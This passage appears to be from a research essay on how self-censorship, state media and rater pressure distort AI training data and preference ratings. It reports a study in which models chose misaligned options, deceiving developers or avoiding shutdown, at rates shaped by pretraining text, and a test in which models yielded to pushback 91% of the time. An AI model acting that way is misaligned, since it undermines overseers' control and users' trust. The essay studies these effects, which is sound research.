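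Any difference between what people value and what they express in public text distorts the record a model learns from, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because better legal protection might bring back people who stopped writing out of fear but won't help if they stopped out of boredom.

### What a model learns from a censored encyclopedia

Government censorship offers a clearer test of whether missing text changes an AI system. Before chatbots, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared embeddings that the same algorithm had produced from Chinese-language Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, a much larger Chinese encyclopedia. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and reviewers check every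 edit before it appears. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the site returned an error.

They measured how much closer each political word was to positive words, such as synonyms of "stability", than to negative ones, such as synonyms of "chaos". In the Baidu embeddings, words about democracy scored about half a standard deviation lower than in the Wikipedia embeddings, and words about the Chinese Communist Party scored more than one standard deviation higher.

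The differences carried over when Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the programs with Baidu embeddings rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than those with Wikipedia embeddings. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong the same democracy that her people had. A program with Baidu embeddings labelled it negative, while the Wikipedia version and the human raters called it positive. The effects were smaller in the most accurate type of program, where the differences for democracy and elections could have been due to chance.

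Dissidents were the main exception. Yang and Roberts expected the Baidu embeddings to portray them more negatively, but found the opposite on one of the two measures. They suggest that Baidu Baike contains too little text about these people for the embeddings to show any strong association. If so, a model trained on almost no text about a dissident will have only weak associations with that person, whereas one trained on attacks may repeat them.

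Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the comparison cannot isolate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. The real-name rule makes self-censorship likely, but the comparison also cannot separate what editors were afraid to write from what reviewers deleted, because both are missing from the finished text.

### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known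 government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the collection through other websites.

The team then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model denied this and called China a democratic country.

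Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect in the same direction, and so did a random sample of Chinese web text with both kinds of news removed. The random sample is the most relevant to self-censorship because it lacks the criticism that ordinary people were afraid to write. But it also contains plenty of sincere support, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that support from the effect of the missing criticism.

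Commercial chatbots show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China when prompted in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models prompted in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues repeated these audits on newer models and got similar results. Developers do not publish their training data, so the link between state media and the commercial models' answers can only be inferred, though the inference is well supported.

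Selective silence can also arise when publishers withdraw. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state and public media in two widely used training collections. In the English collection, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise occurred because independent public broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages, while the controlled outlets did not. In the formula's terms, b fell sharply while a barely changed, for reasons unrelated to fear.

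The 93% is less alarming than it sounds because state media of every kind made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The researchers also applied 2025 labels, which count the US government's Voice of America as controlled, to every year. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The effect could be much larger in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of the state media pages in each language.

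*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, including LGBT rights, because Russian law punishes people for contradicting the state. They attribute the agreement in that text to "legal suppression of the alternatives" rather than real consensus. Filtering removes the false majority but cannot supply the views that people withheld, so the model ends up with less information about what Russians think.

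### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most controlled experiment on the content of training text tested the effect of text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of general text. One read ordinary web text, and a second read the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One version's documents showed the systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

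The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the artificial documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
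| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered, while the effect of adding text about misbehaving AI did not. Some of the benefit survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one at this stage, so a skew in the text does not always produce the same skew in the finished assistant.

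The filtered model comes closest to testing how missing text affects what a model learns. The filter flagged about 9% of the documents, and replacing them with other text cut misaligned choices by 14 points. However, the researchers removed discussion of AI in general, whereas self-censorship removes one side of an argument. The artificial documents also described the exact role the model had to play in the test, with about 2,800 documents for each scenario. Opinions about a drug-treatment clinic are less directly tied to how an assistant behaves, so a missing 1% of posts about clinics would probably matter less.

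No one seems to have deleted a known fraction of one side's posts on a contested issue, trained a model on the rest and measured how its answers changed. The encyclopedia, state-media and AI experiments together make it likely that such deletion would change the model's answers, but they don't show by how much.

### How far models are from the polls

Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls might seem a more direct way to find out whether it has a distorted picture of the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They scored the match between a model and the public as

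1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answer options in order, and W is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The results also show that a finished model's politics may not come from public text. OpenAI's small base model ada, trained only on internet text, scored 0.81 with very conservative Americans and 0.79 with very liberal ones. The company's text-davinci-003, also trained on human feedback, scored 0.66 and 0.71. Human feedback seems to have moved the models away from the public as a whole and towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. On one question, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

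Later work found a similar skew by class. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and to those of people in more Western countries.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a much larger mismatch in South Korea. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to choose between two positions on eight policy questions. Its answers differed from the public's by 41 points on average, and on six of the eight questions it chose the same side almost every time. The Korean public never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. Telling the model to answer as particular citizens, with an age, sex, education and region, reduced the average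 gap only to about 30 points. The researchers used a setting that makes the model give its most likely answer, which can make a slight lean look nearly unanimous. But allowing more randomness hardly changed the gap for the simulated citizens.

Models do much better when researchers ask them to predict a poll's results instead of answering it. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of about 80% of the differences between population groups right, and moving about 6% of the answers would have made their predicted distributions match the real ones. Jang's simulated citizens matched the direction of such differences in only 49 of 110 comparisons. These two studies covered different countries and questions, but Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional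 responses*, found the same contrast within a single older model, GPT-4o mini. In 77% of cases, asking it for a whole distribution gave a better match than asking it to play individual respondents.

A model can therefore predict roughly what the public tells pollsters and still give a very different answer when someone asks for its view. Some of the apparent distortion in its picture of the public comes from how it answers such questions.

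### Why a poll is an imperfect yardstick

Polls have their own errors. Sensitivity bias distorts answers on some subjects, and fewer people now agree to take part. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) notes that polls underestimated support for Trump in 2016 and 2020. If the people who refuse to answer a survey also avoid posting online, their views will be missing from both the poll and the training text, and comparing the two will not reveal this.

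The comparison can also leave out the most sensitive questions. Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions that at least one model had refused every time. Most were about controversial subjects or specific institutions, and four were among those that survey respondents had most often left unanswered. They needed answers from every model to compare the models fairly, but the result is least informative about the subjects on which people are most likely to hide their views.

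A model that perfectly matched a Chinese poll on presidential term limits would reproduce any pretence in the respondents' answers, so a model that matched it less well might be closer to private opinion. Out of a related worry, Santurkar and colleagues offered their questions as a way to find problems and warned developers against simply training models to score well on them.

In open societies, direct and list answers differ on average by at most about ten points on the subjects researchers have tested most. Polling errors therefore can't plausibly account for most of the 41-point Korean mismatch. But they could easily hide a distortion of five or ten points, or make one appear where none exists, and self-censorship might produce a distortion of about that size.

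### Could AI add to the pressure to stay silent?

People consider what others think before they speak, and many now ask chatbots about public affairs. If a chatbot learned from a record in which some of one side's supporters had kept quiet, it could make that side look even smaller. More of them might then keep quiet, and the next chatbot would learn from an even more lopsided record.

There is reasonable evidence that models favour what is already common. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes "frequency bias", in which a model choosing between politically loaded words disproportionately picks the more common one. At the extreme, a chatbot that always gave its most likely answer would turn a 67% majority in its training text into 100% of its replies. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares this to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's "das Man", the anonymous "one"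 in phrases such as "one says". When models played American survey respondents, they gave the typical view of a group, with much less variety than its members showed.

AI summaries have a similar problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life, and asked respondents whether they thought theirs was a minority view. Every model tested represented the minority opinions less well in its summaries. This is partly unavoidable because any short summary has less room for rare views, but a politician who reads only the summary will still underestimate those views.

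Models have also learned people's mistakes about what others think. For example, most people underestimate how many others support action on climate change. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict these mistaken impressions in 125 countries, and the best model's predictions were off by about five points on average. This shows that models can reproduce the error on request, but not that they pass it on when a user asks what most people think.

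The weakest link is the last one, from what a chatbot says to whether people speak. In Morales and Samahita's experiment, raising the reported share of others who spoke up by about 50 points raised willingness to publish by only five points. A rough calculation shows what such a weak reaction could do. In the earlier example, 40% of the population hold A, and the posting rate is 0.3 for A's supporters and 0.1 for their opponents. The calculation assumes that people knew the true split until a chatbot told them that 67% hold A. If each extra ten points of apparent support adds one point to the supporters' posting rate and takes one point from the opponents', A's share of the record rises from 67% to 75%. If each new chatbot learns from the record shaped by the previous one, the share settles at about 79%.

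So the loop could make a bad record noticeably worse without making it unanimous. The result depends on strong assumptions, above all that people believe the chatbot and have no other source of information. Nobody seems to have tested whether people post less after a chatbot tells them they are in the minority.

The same mechanism could also reduce self-censorship. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably help form the preferences they are supposed to learn, and that developers should govern this influence instead of treating preferences as fixed. A chatbot that accurately reported how many people support climate action would correct a common underestimate and might make some supporters more willing to speak up. The best models already predict many poll results well, so whether they ease the pressure to self-censor or add to it may depend largely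 on whether they report the range of opinion or repeat only the most common view.

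## Are ratings, likes and chats with AI distorted too?

Ratings, likes and private chats expose people less than public posts do. Someone who compares two chatbot answers on a rating platform has no followers to offend and often uses a pseudonym. If people hide their views mainly from friends, colleagues and strangers online, they should be more honest in this kind of feedback than in public text.

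Somebody usually sees people's ratings of AI and their chats with it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a system in which AI companies hire raters through outside vendors, which choose, train and assess them. Raters learn from guidelines what a good answer looks like, and those who depend on the work have a reason to give the expected rating. This could meet all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions for sensitivity bias: the rater has the AI company in mind, the company can see the ratings, the rater can tell from the guidelines what the company wants, and the company can stop sending work. AI companies also keep records of users' chats.

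### When X hid who liked what

Likes on X offer a rare test of whether privacy changes feedback. On 12 June 2024, X began hiding who had liked a post from everyone except its author. If people had been holding back likes to protect their reputations, divisive and embarrassing posts should have gained likes after the change.

Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, looked for such a rise in 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering eight weeks before the change and four weeks after it. The risky accounts belonged to American politicians, political influencers, performers on the adult site OnlyFans, and people whom the Southern Poverty Law Center lists as extremists. Actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers served as the comparison. In simplified form, the estimate is

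effect = (risky likes after ÷ risky likes before) ÷ (safe likes after ÷ safe likes before) − 1

The researchers estimated that the change increased likes on risky posts by about 1% relative to likes on safe ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3% to +4.4%. They also compared likes with reposts on the same risky posts, since reposts had stayed public, and found a difference of −1% (−2.5% to +0.5%). The results were similar when they looked four months after the change instead of four weeks.

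Likes for the extremists rose by 6% compared with safe accounts, and likes for left-leaning influencers by 13%. But neither group's likes rose relative to its reposts, so these accounts had probably just become more popular.

Chuai and colleagues also asked 203 American X users to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to like posts on various subjects if their likes were public and if they were private. Privacy raised the average rating on all six controversial subjects, from 3.3 points for Black Lives Matter to 5.1 for immigration. It made no clear difference for art or for charities that fight hunger, but it added 3.7 points for pop culture, so part of the increase may have little to do with controversy.

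These increases were statistically significant for all six topics when measured as the change within each person, which is the better test because the same people answered about both public and private likes. The researchers play the increases down because the averages for the two kinds of likes have overlapping confidence intervals. The increases amount to 8–14% of the starting levels, far more than the change on the platform itself.

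### Why the likes hardly moved

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Almost half of the people surveyed learned only from the survey that likes had become private, so perhaps half of all users knew. Chuai and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people act on about half of their intentions. Halving 8–14% twice leaves a rise of 2–3.5%, too small for the main comparison to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that any effect is practically nil, meaning within 1% either way, but their interval is too wide to support that. The comparison with reposts is harder to reconcile with a rise of 2% or more. It could miss such a rise only if extra likes led X's algorithm to show a post to more people, some of whom then reposted it.

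Habit may explain much of the gap between what people intend and what they do, since people like posts without thinking about who can see it. Automated and very active accounts also supply a large share of likes, and bots aren't affected by worries about reputation. Some people already used a second, anonymous account for anything risky, so the change gave them nothing new.

Authors can still see who liked their posts, which might deter someone from liking a friend's remark about abortion. That explanation is less convincing for the accounts in this study, because someone who likes an OnlyFans performer's post is probably more worried about an employer seeing the like than about the performer seeing it.

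Kuran's idea of reputational rewards suggests another possibility. Some people like a politician's posts so that their friends will notice. Hiding names removes that reward along with the risk, so some users who had feared being seen may have started liking posts, while some who had wanted to be seen stopped. The total could then stay the same even though the likes had become more sincere. Chuai and colleagues had only totals, so they could not check this.

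The result is mildly reassuring for a developer who treats likes as ratings, because fear of being seen does not seem to have suppressed a large share of likes on X, at least for well-known accounts.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ratings can misrepresent what people want even when nobody is afraid. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question twice, months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. Many had no real opinion but answered anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people judge a medical treatment differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die.

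In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both in two collections of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. PluriHarms contains ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful requests to a chatbot are.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a rater scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four other cases to confusion or careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

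These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, and the researchers classified none of those as a non-attitude. The PRISM cases therefore show that raters can be inconsistent about greetings, but they provide little evidence about values.

PluriHarms is more informative on that point because it includes three pairs of requests that differ only in wording. In 16.7% of comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

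### What happens when the inconsistent raters go

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore move the overall average by about half that gap, 6.6 points.

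To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the less consistent half would flip the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

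Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme compared with how much they varied overall. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so some raters may have been counted as inconsistent because they read more carefully. For example, a rater who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for methods would look less consistent than one who marks every question about self-harm as dangerous.

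None of this undermines the narrower finding that rewording a request can greatly change its rating. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers cannot solve the problem by recruiting raters with particular traits. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, it is still unknown whether filtering raters in this way produces a better reward model.

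### Why consistency checks miss falsification

An inconsistent rater and a rater who hides a preference leave different traces:

| Kind of answer | Private view | Asked again later | Asked in other words | Asked when nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None | Varies | Varies | Still varies |
| Constructed preference | Formed while answering | May change | Often changes | No particular shift |
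| Different reading of the question | Real, but about something else | Same | Usually the same | Same |
| Falsified preference | Real, but different from the answer | Same | Same | Moves towards the private view |

A rater who believes the client wants every joke about religion marked as harmful can mark them all that way, whatever the wording. Repeating questions will not expose this rater, and only changing who can see the answers might. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a similar problem arises when raters interpret a question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while rating different things.

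Filtering for consistency could increase the share of falsified ratings in the data. Suppose 20 of 100 raters consistently give the answer they think the client wants, and half of the 80 sincere raters are inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters leaves 60 people, and the share who falsify rises from 20% to 33%. In PluriHarms, the consistent raters gave stricter harm ratings. This might reflect firmer values or a habit of giving the answer that looks responsible, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

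### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences by adapting a psychology experiment. In the original, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

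Wu recruited 50 people on the research platform Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a widely used open dataset and sometimes had to justify their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 91% had no preference. AI raters, whose work Wu checked by hand, compared each written justification with the two answers:

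| Justification | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In a third of the trials, people still described their real choice, perhaps because they remembered it and did not read the page closely. Only a fifth were clear cases of someone defending the wrong answer.

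Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them, or noticed at the time and decided not to contradict the people paying them, which would be a small instance of self-censorship by raters. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. In ordinary rating work, raters also rarely have to give reasons or have one of the answers hidden from them, so the 91% may not apply there.

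Wu's second result is more relevant to falsification. He trained reward models on the same dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy on a clean set of test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. Yet reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers in a small model, and reversing 33% did the same in a larger one.

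Reversing 30% of the labels did limited damage when Wu chose clear-cut pairs, but almost eliminated the reward signal when he chose close calls. In Kuran's formula, a person gives up little honesty by misstating a slight preference, so falsification should be most common in close calls. Real developers would also have more trouble noticing the problem than Wu did, because their test pairs usually come from the same kind of raters as their training pairs and would contain the same false answers.

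### Tired and distressed raters: a proposal without data

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the state raters are in while they work is another source of error. They hypothesise that people under sustained strain, for example after reading many messages about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Such raters would not be falsifying their preferences, since they would be reporting what they really prefer at that moment. But a chatbot trained on their choices might comfort people when it should direct them to help.

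Their calculation applies to any bias that pushes ratings in one direction, including fear. If a fraction f of ratings comes from affected raters, and the bias shifts their chance of choosing one answer by δ, that answer's overall share shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more ratings does not correct it.

A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the favoured answer 0.12 higher. Training the chatbot on that reward multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ sets how strongly developers penalise the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With λ = 1 the odds rise by 13%, but with λ = 0.1 they more than triple. These figures assume ideal training, and the values of f, δ and λ are illustrative.

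Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested any of this on raters. The evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. They make five predictions. The most direct is that preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing content, but only AI companies and their vendors hold the records needed to check it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model. It would test their measuring tools but could not show that strain caused anything.

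### Do raters give clients what they want?

Instructions and page design affect ratings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both, along with fatigue and culture, among the reasons human judgements vary. Wu cites a 2025 experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted people's choices. This shows that a client can steer raters, deliberately or not, but not that raters guess at a client's unstated wishes and answer accordingly.

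If a client's guidelines define medical advice without a warning as harmful, a rater who privately disagrees but applies the rule is doing the job and isn't deceiving anyone. The error comes later, if somebody treats the ratings as evidence of what the public values.

Small tendencies in ratings can matter because reward models may exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind several popular reward models. When only one answer used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature. Across five features, including length, jargon and flattery, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12),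 but a reward model tended to score that answer higher (+0.36). If raters leaned only slightly towards what they thought a client wanted, a reward model might learn a much stronger preference for it.

Replacing human raters with AI does not remove the pressure to agree. Wu asked 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to choose between answers, then told them the other answer was much better. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

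### Are people franker with a chatbot?

People seem somewhat more willing to admit embarrassing things to a machine. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, an experiment from 2015, people reported more socially undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones. The difference varied by question and was clear for drinking, for example. People also disclosed more by text message than by phone call, so part of the advantage of chatbots may come from typing.

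Studies with modern chatbots find a weaker preference for disclosing things to a machine. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), 14 participants said they would find it easier to disclose some things to a chatbot, six preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. Five of the 15 people interviewed for *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt more comfortable because nobody was observing or judging them. However, some participants gave shallower answers because they felt no need to make an effort for a machine.

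Other results point the other way. People disclosed more to a chatbot when they believed it was human, according to Dolan's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (2025). *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) suggests this may be because chatbots, though valued for not judging people, lack the empathy that builds trust. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three small laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which people answered personal questions from a human, a robot and a smart speaker. The topics they talked about did not differ significantly, according to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025).

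Many people confide in chatbots despite privacy worries, but those worries make some users careful. Many respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) told chatbots things they would not tell another person, although courts can demand the records and companies' terms allow training on the chats. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), some Reddit users described wording their prompts to protect their privacy when discussing their mental health.

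Nearly all of this concerns health, habits and feelings. Someone may tell a chatbot about their drinking because no person will look shocked, but avoid asking about a banned political party because the police could obtain the log. So candour about personal problems doesn't show that chats reveal hidden political views.

### The best-supported distortion

The evidence is strongest that ratings depend on how a question looks and what comes to the rater's mind. Several teams have found this with different data and methods, and it agrees with decades of survey research. The size of the effect is less certain because the headline figures from PluriHarms and the choice-blindness experiment have problems. The evidence that fear suppresses likes is weaker, and the effect of raters' working conditions is still a hypothesis.

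A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that directly measured preference falsification in the data used to train AI. The X study comes closest, but it covers likes on a social network rather than ratings collected by an AI company. To measure it directly, researchers would have to vary who can see the ratings, much as Morales and Samahita varied whether people's answers might appear on Twitter. AI companies and their vendors could run that experiment on their own raters for little more than an ordinary batch of ratings costs.

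## Can hidden preferences be recovered from existing data?

Developers cannot recover hidden preferences from public data alone, because the same public record could result from many different combinations of belief and fear. A small amount of outside information, such as a few hundred honest anonymous answers, can greatly narrow the possibilities. But every recovery method also needs assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

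### Adding reputation to the choice model

In the Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models, the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on Δu, the difference in their value to the rater:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−Δu)

According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), RLHF and DPO, a popular training method that skips the separate reward model, both rest on this formula. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF methods treat stated preferences as a true reward plus random noise. But fear pushes many people the same way, so it isn't random noise.

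Kuran's reputational motive can enter the formula as one more term:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Δu + vΔr))

Here Δr is how much better A is than B for the chooser's reputation, and v is the choice's visibility, from 0 if nobody can see it to 1 if everybody can. Δu + vΔr equals the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of people choosing A to people choosing B.

Suppose 60% of people choose A in public. The log-odds are ln(60/40), or 0.41, so with v = 1 the two terms must add up to 0.41. Many pairs do:

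| Share who would choose A in private | Δu | Δr | Share who choose A in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 1.79 | 60% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.39 | −0.98 | 60% |

A million more public choices would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not help show which row is correct. In statistical terms, the sum is identifiable, meaning that enough data of this kind would determine it, but Δu is not.

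Training can turn this uncertainty into a large error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part and shows that RLHF amplifies both. With a weak penalty on changing the chatbot's behaviour (λ = 0.1, as before), a reward difference of 0.41 would raise how often it gives A from 50% of the time to about 98%. If only 40% of people prefer A in private, training on their private choices would have made it give A about 2% of the time.

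### Comparing public and private answers

Now suppose a second random group answers the same question in private, and 40% choose A. With v = 0 the reputational term vanishes, so Δu is −0.41 and Δr must be 0.81. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) recommends a similar comparison, between preferences measured without social information and choices made under external social influence. Without that control, researchers could mistake shared tastes for pressure, because people tend to surround themselves with others who have similar preferences.

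This works only if the private answers are honest. If the second group still felt a quarter of the public pressure, the true share preferring A would be 34% rather than 40%.

The method also assumes that Δu stays the same whoever is watching. Someone speaking in front of the neighbours may think harder about what is good for them, and so come to value the options differently. Researchers would then mistake a change of mind for pressure. They can reduce this problem by changing as little as possible besides visibility. In the economics experiment *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), players could always see how their spending on status goods compared with that of their peers. In seven sessions they also saw usernames, so each player knew the others could see exactly what he or she had spent, while in seven other sessions the usernames were hidden. A platform could likewise hide names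 and change nothing else on the page.

If complete privacy is impossible, private preferences can still be estimated from answers given at two levels of visibility, provided somebody knows how much pressure one level exerts relative to the other. Suppose 60% of people choose A under their own names and 50% do when only the AI company can see their answers. If being seen by the company exerts half the pressure of full publicity, the formula implies that 40% would choose A in private. If it exerts a fifth, the estimate is 47%.

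Even a perfect comparison gives only the net effect. If the share of people who say they prefer A falls from 60% to 40%, it could mean that 20 people in 100 were pretending to prefer A, or that 30 were pretending to prefer A and 10 to prefer B. Developers could correct the total, but they could not tell which individual ratings to change.

### When people care what their choices reveal

The formula also assumes that value and reputation are added together. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) examines what happens without that assumption. In its example, Alice chooses among political blogs while a company or government agency watches. She likes one blog best but may read another to hide her politics from the observer.

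They assumed that Alice has a stable ranking of the blogs and always prefers to reveal less about it. Even so, they proved that any pattern of choices is compatible with any ranking, because privacy concerns can explain whatever she does. The observer cannot solve this problem by choosing which blogs to offer her.

An additive version of the model does rule out some behaviour. In it, Alice gets the value of the blog she picks, minus a penalty for each blog that her choice reveals she ranks lower. Suppose she picks blog A over B, but switches to B when C or D alone is added to the menu. Under this model, she then can't pick A when both are added. Researchers can test for patterns like this, but even if Alice's choices fit the model, the test would not reveal how much she likes each blog. Most preference data for chatbots come from two-item menus, where the choice depends only on value and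 penalties combined.

### Separating what people want from how they act

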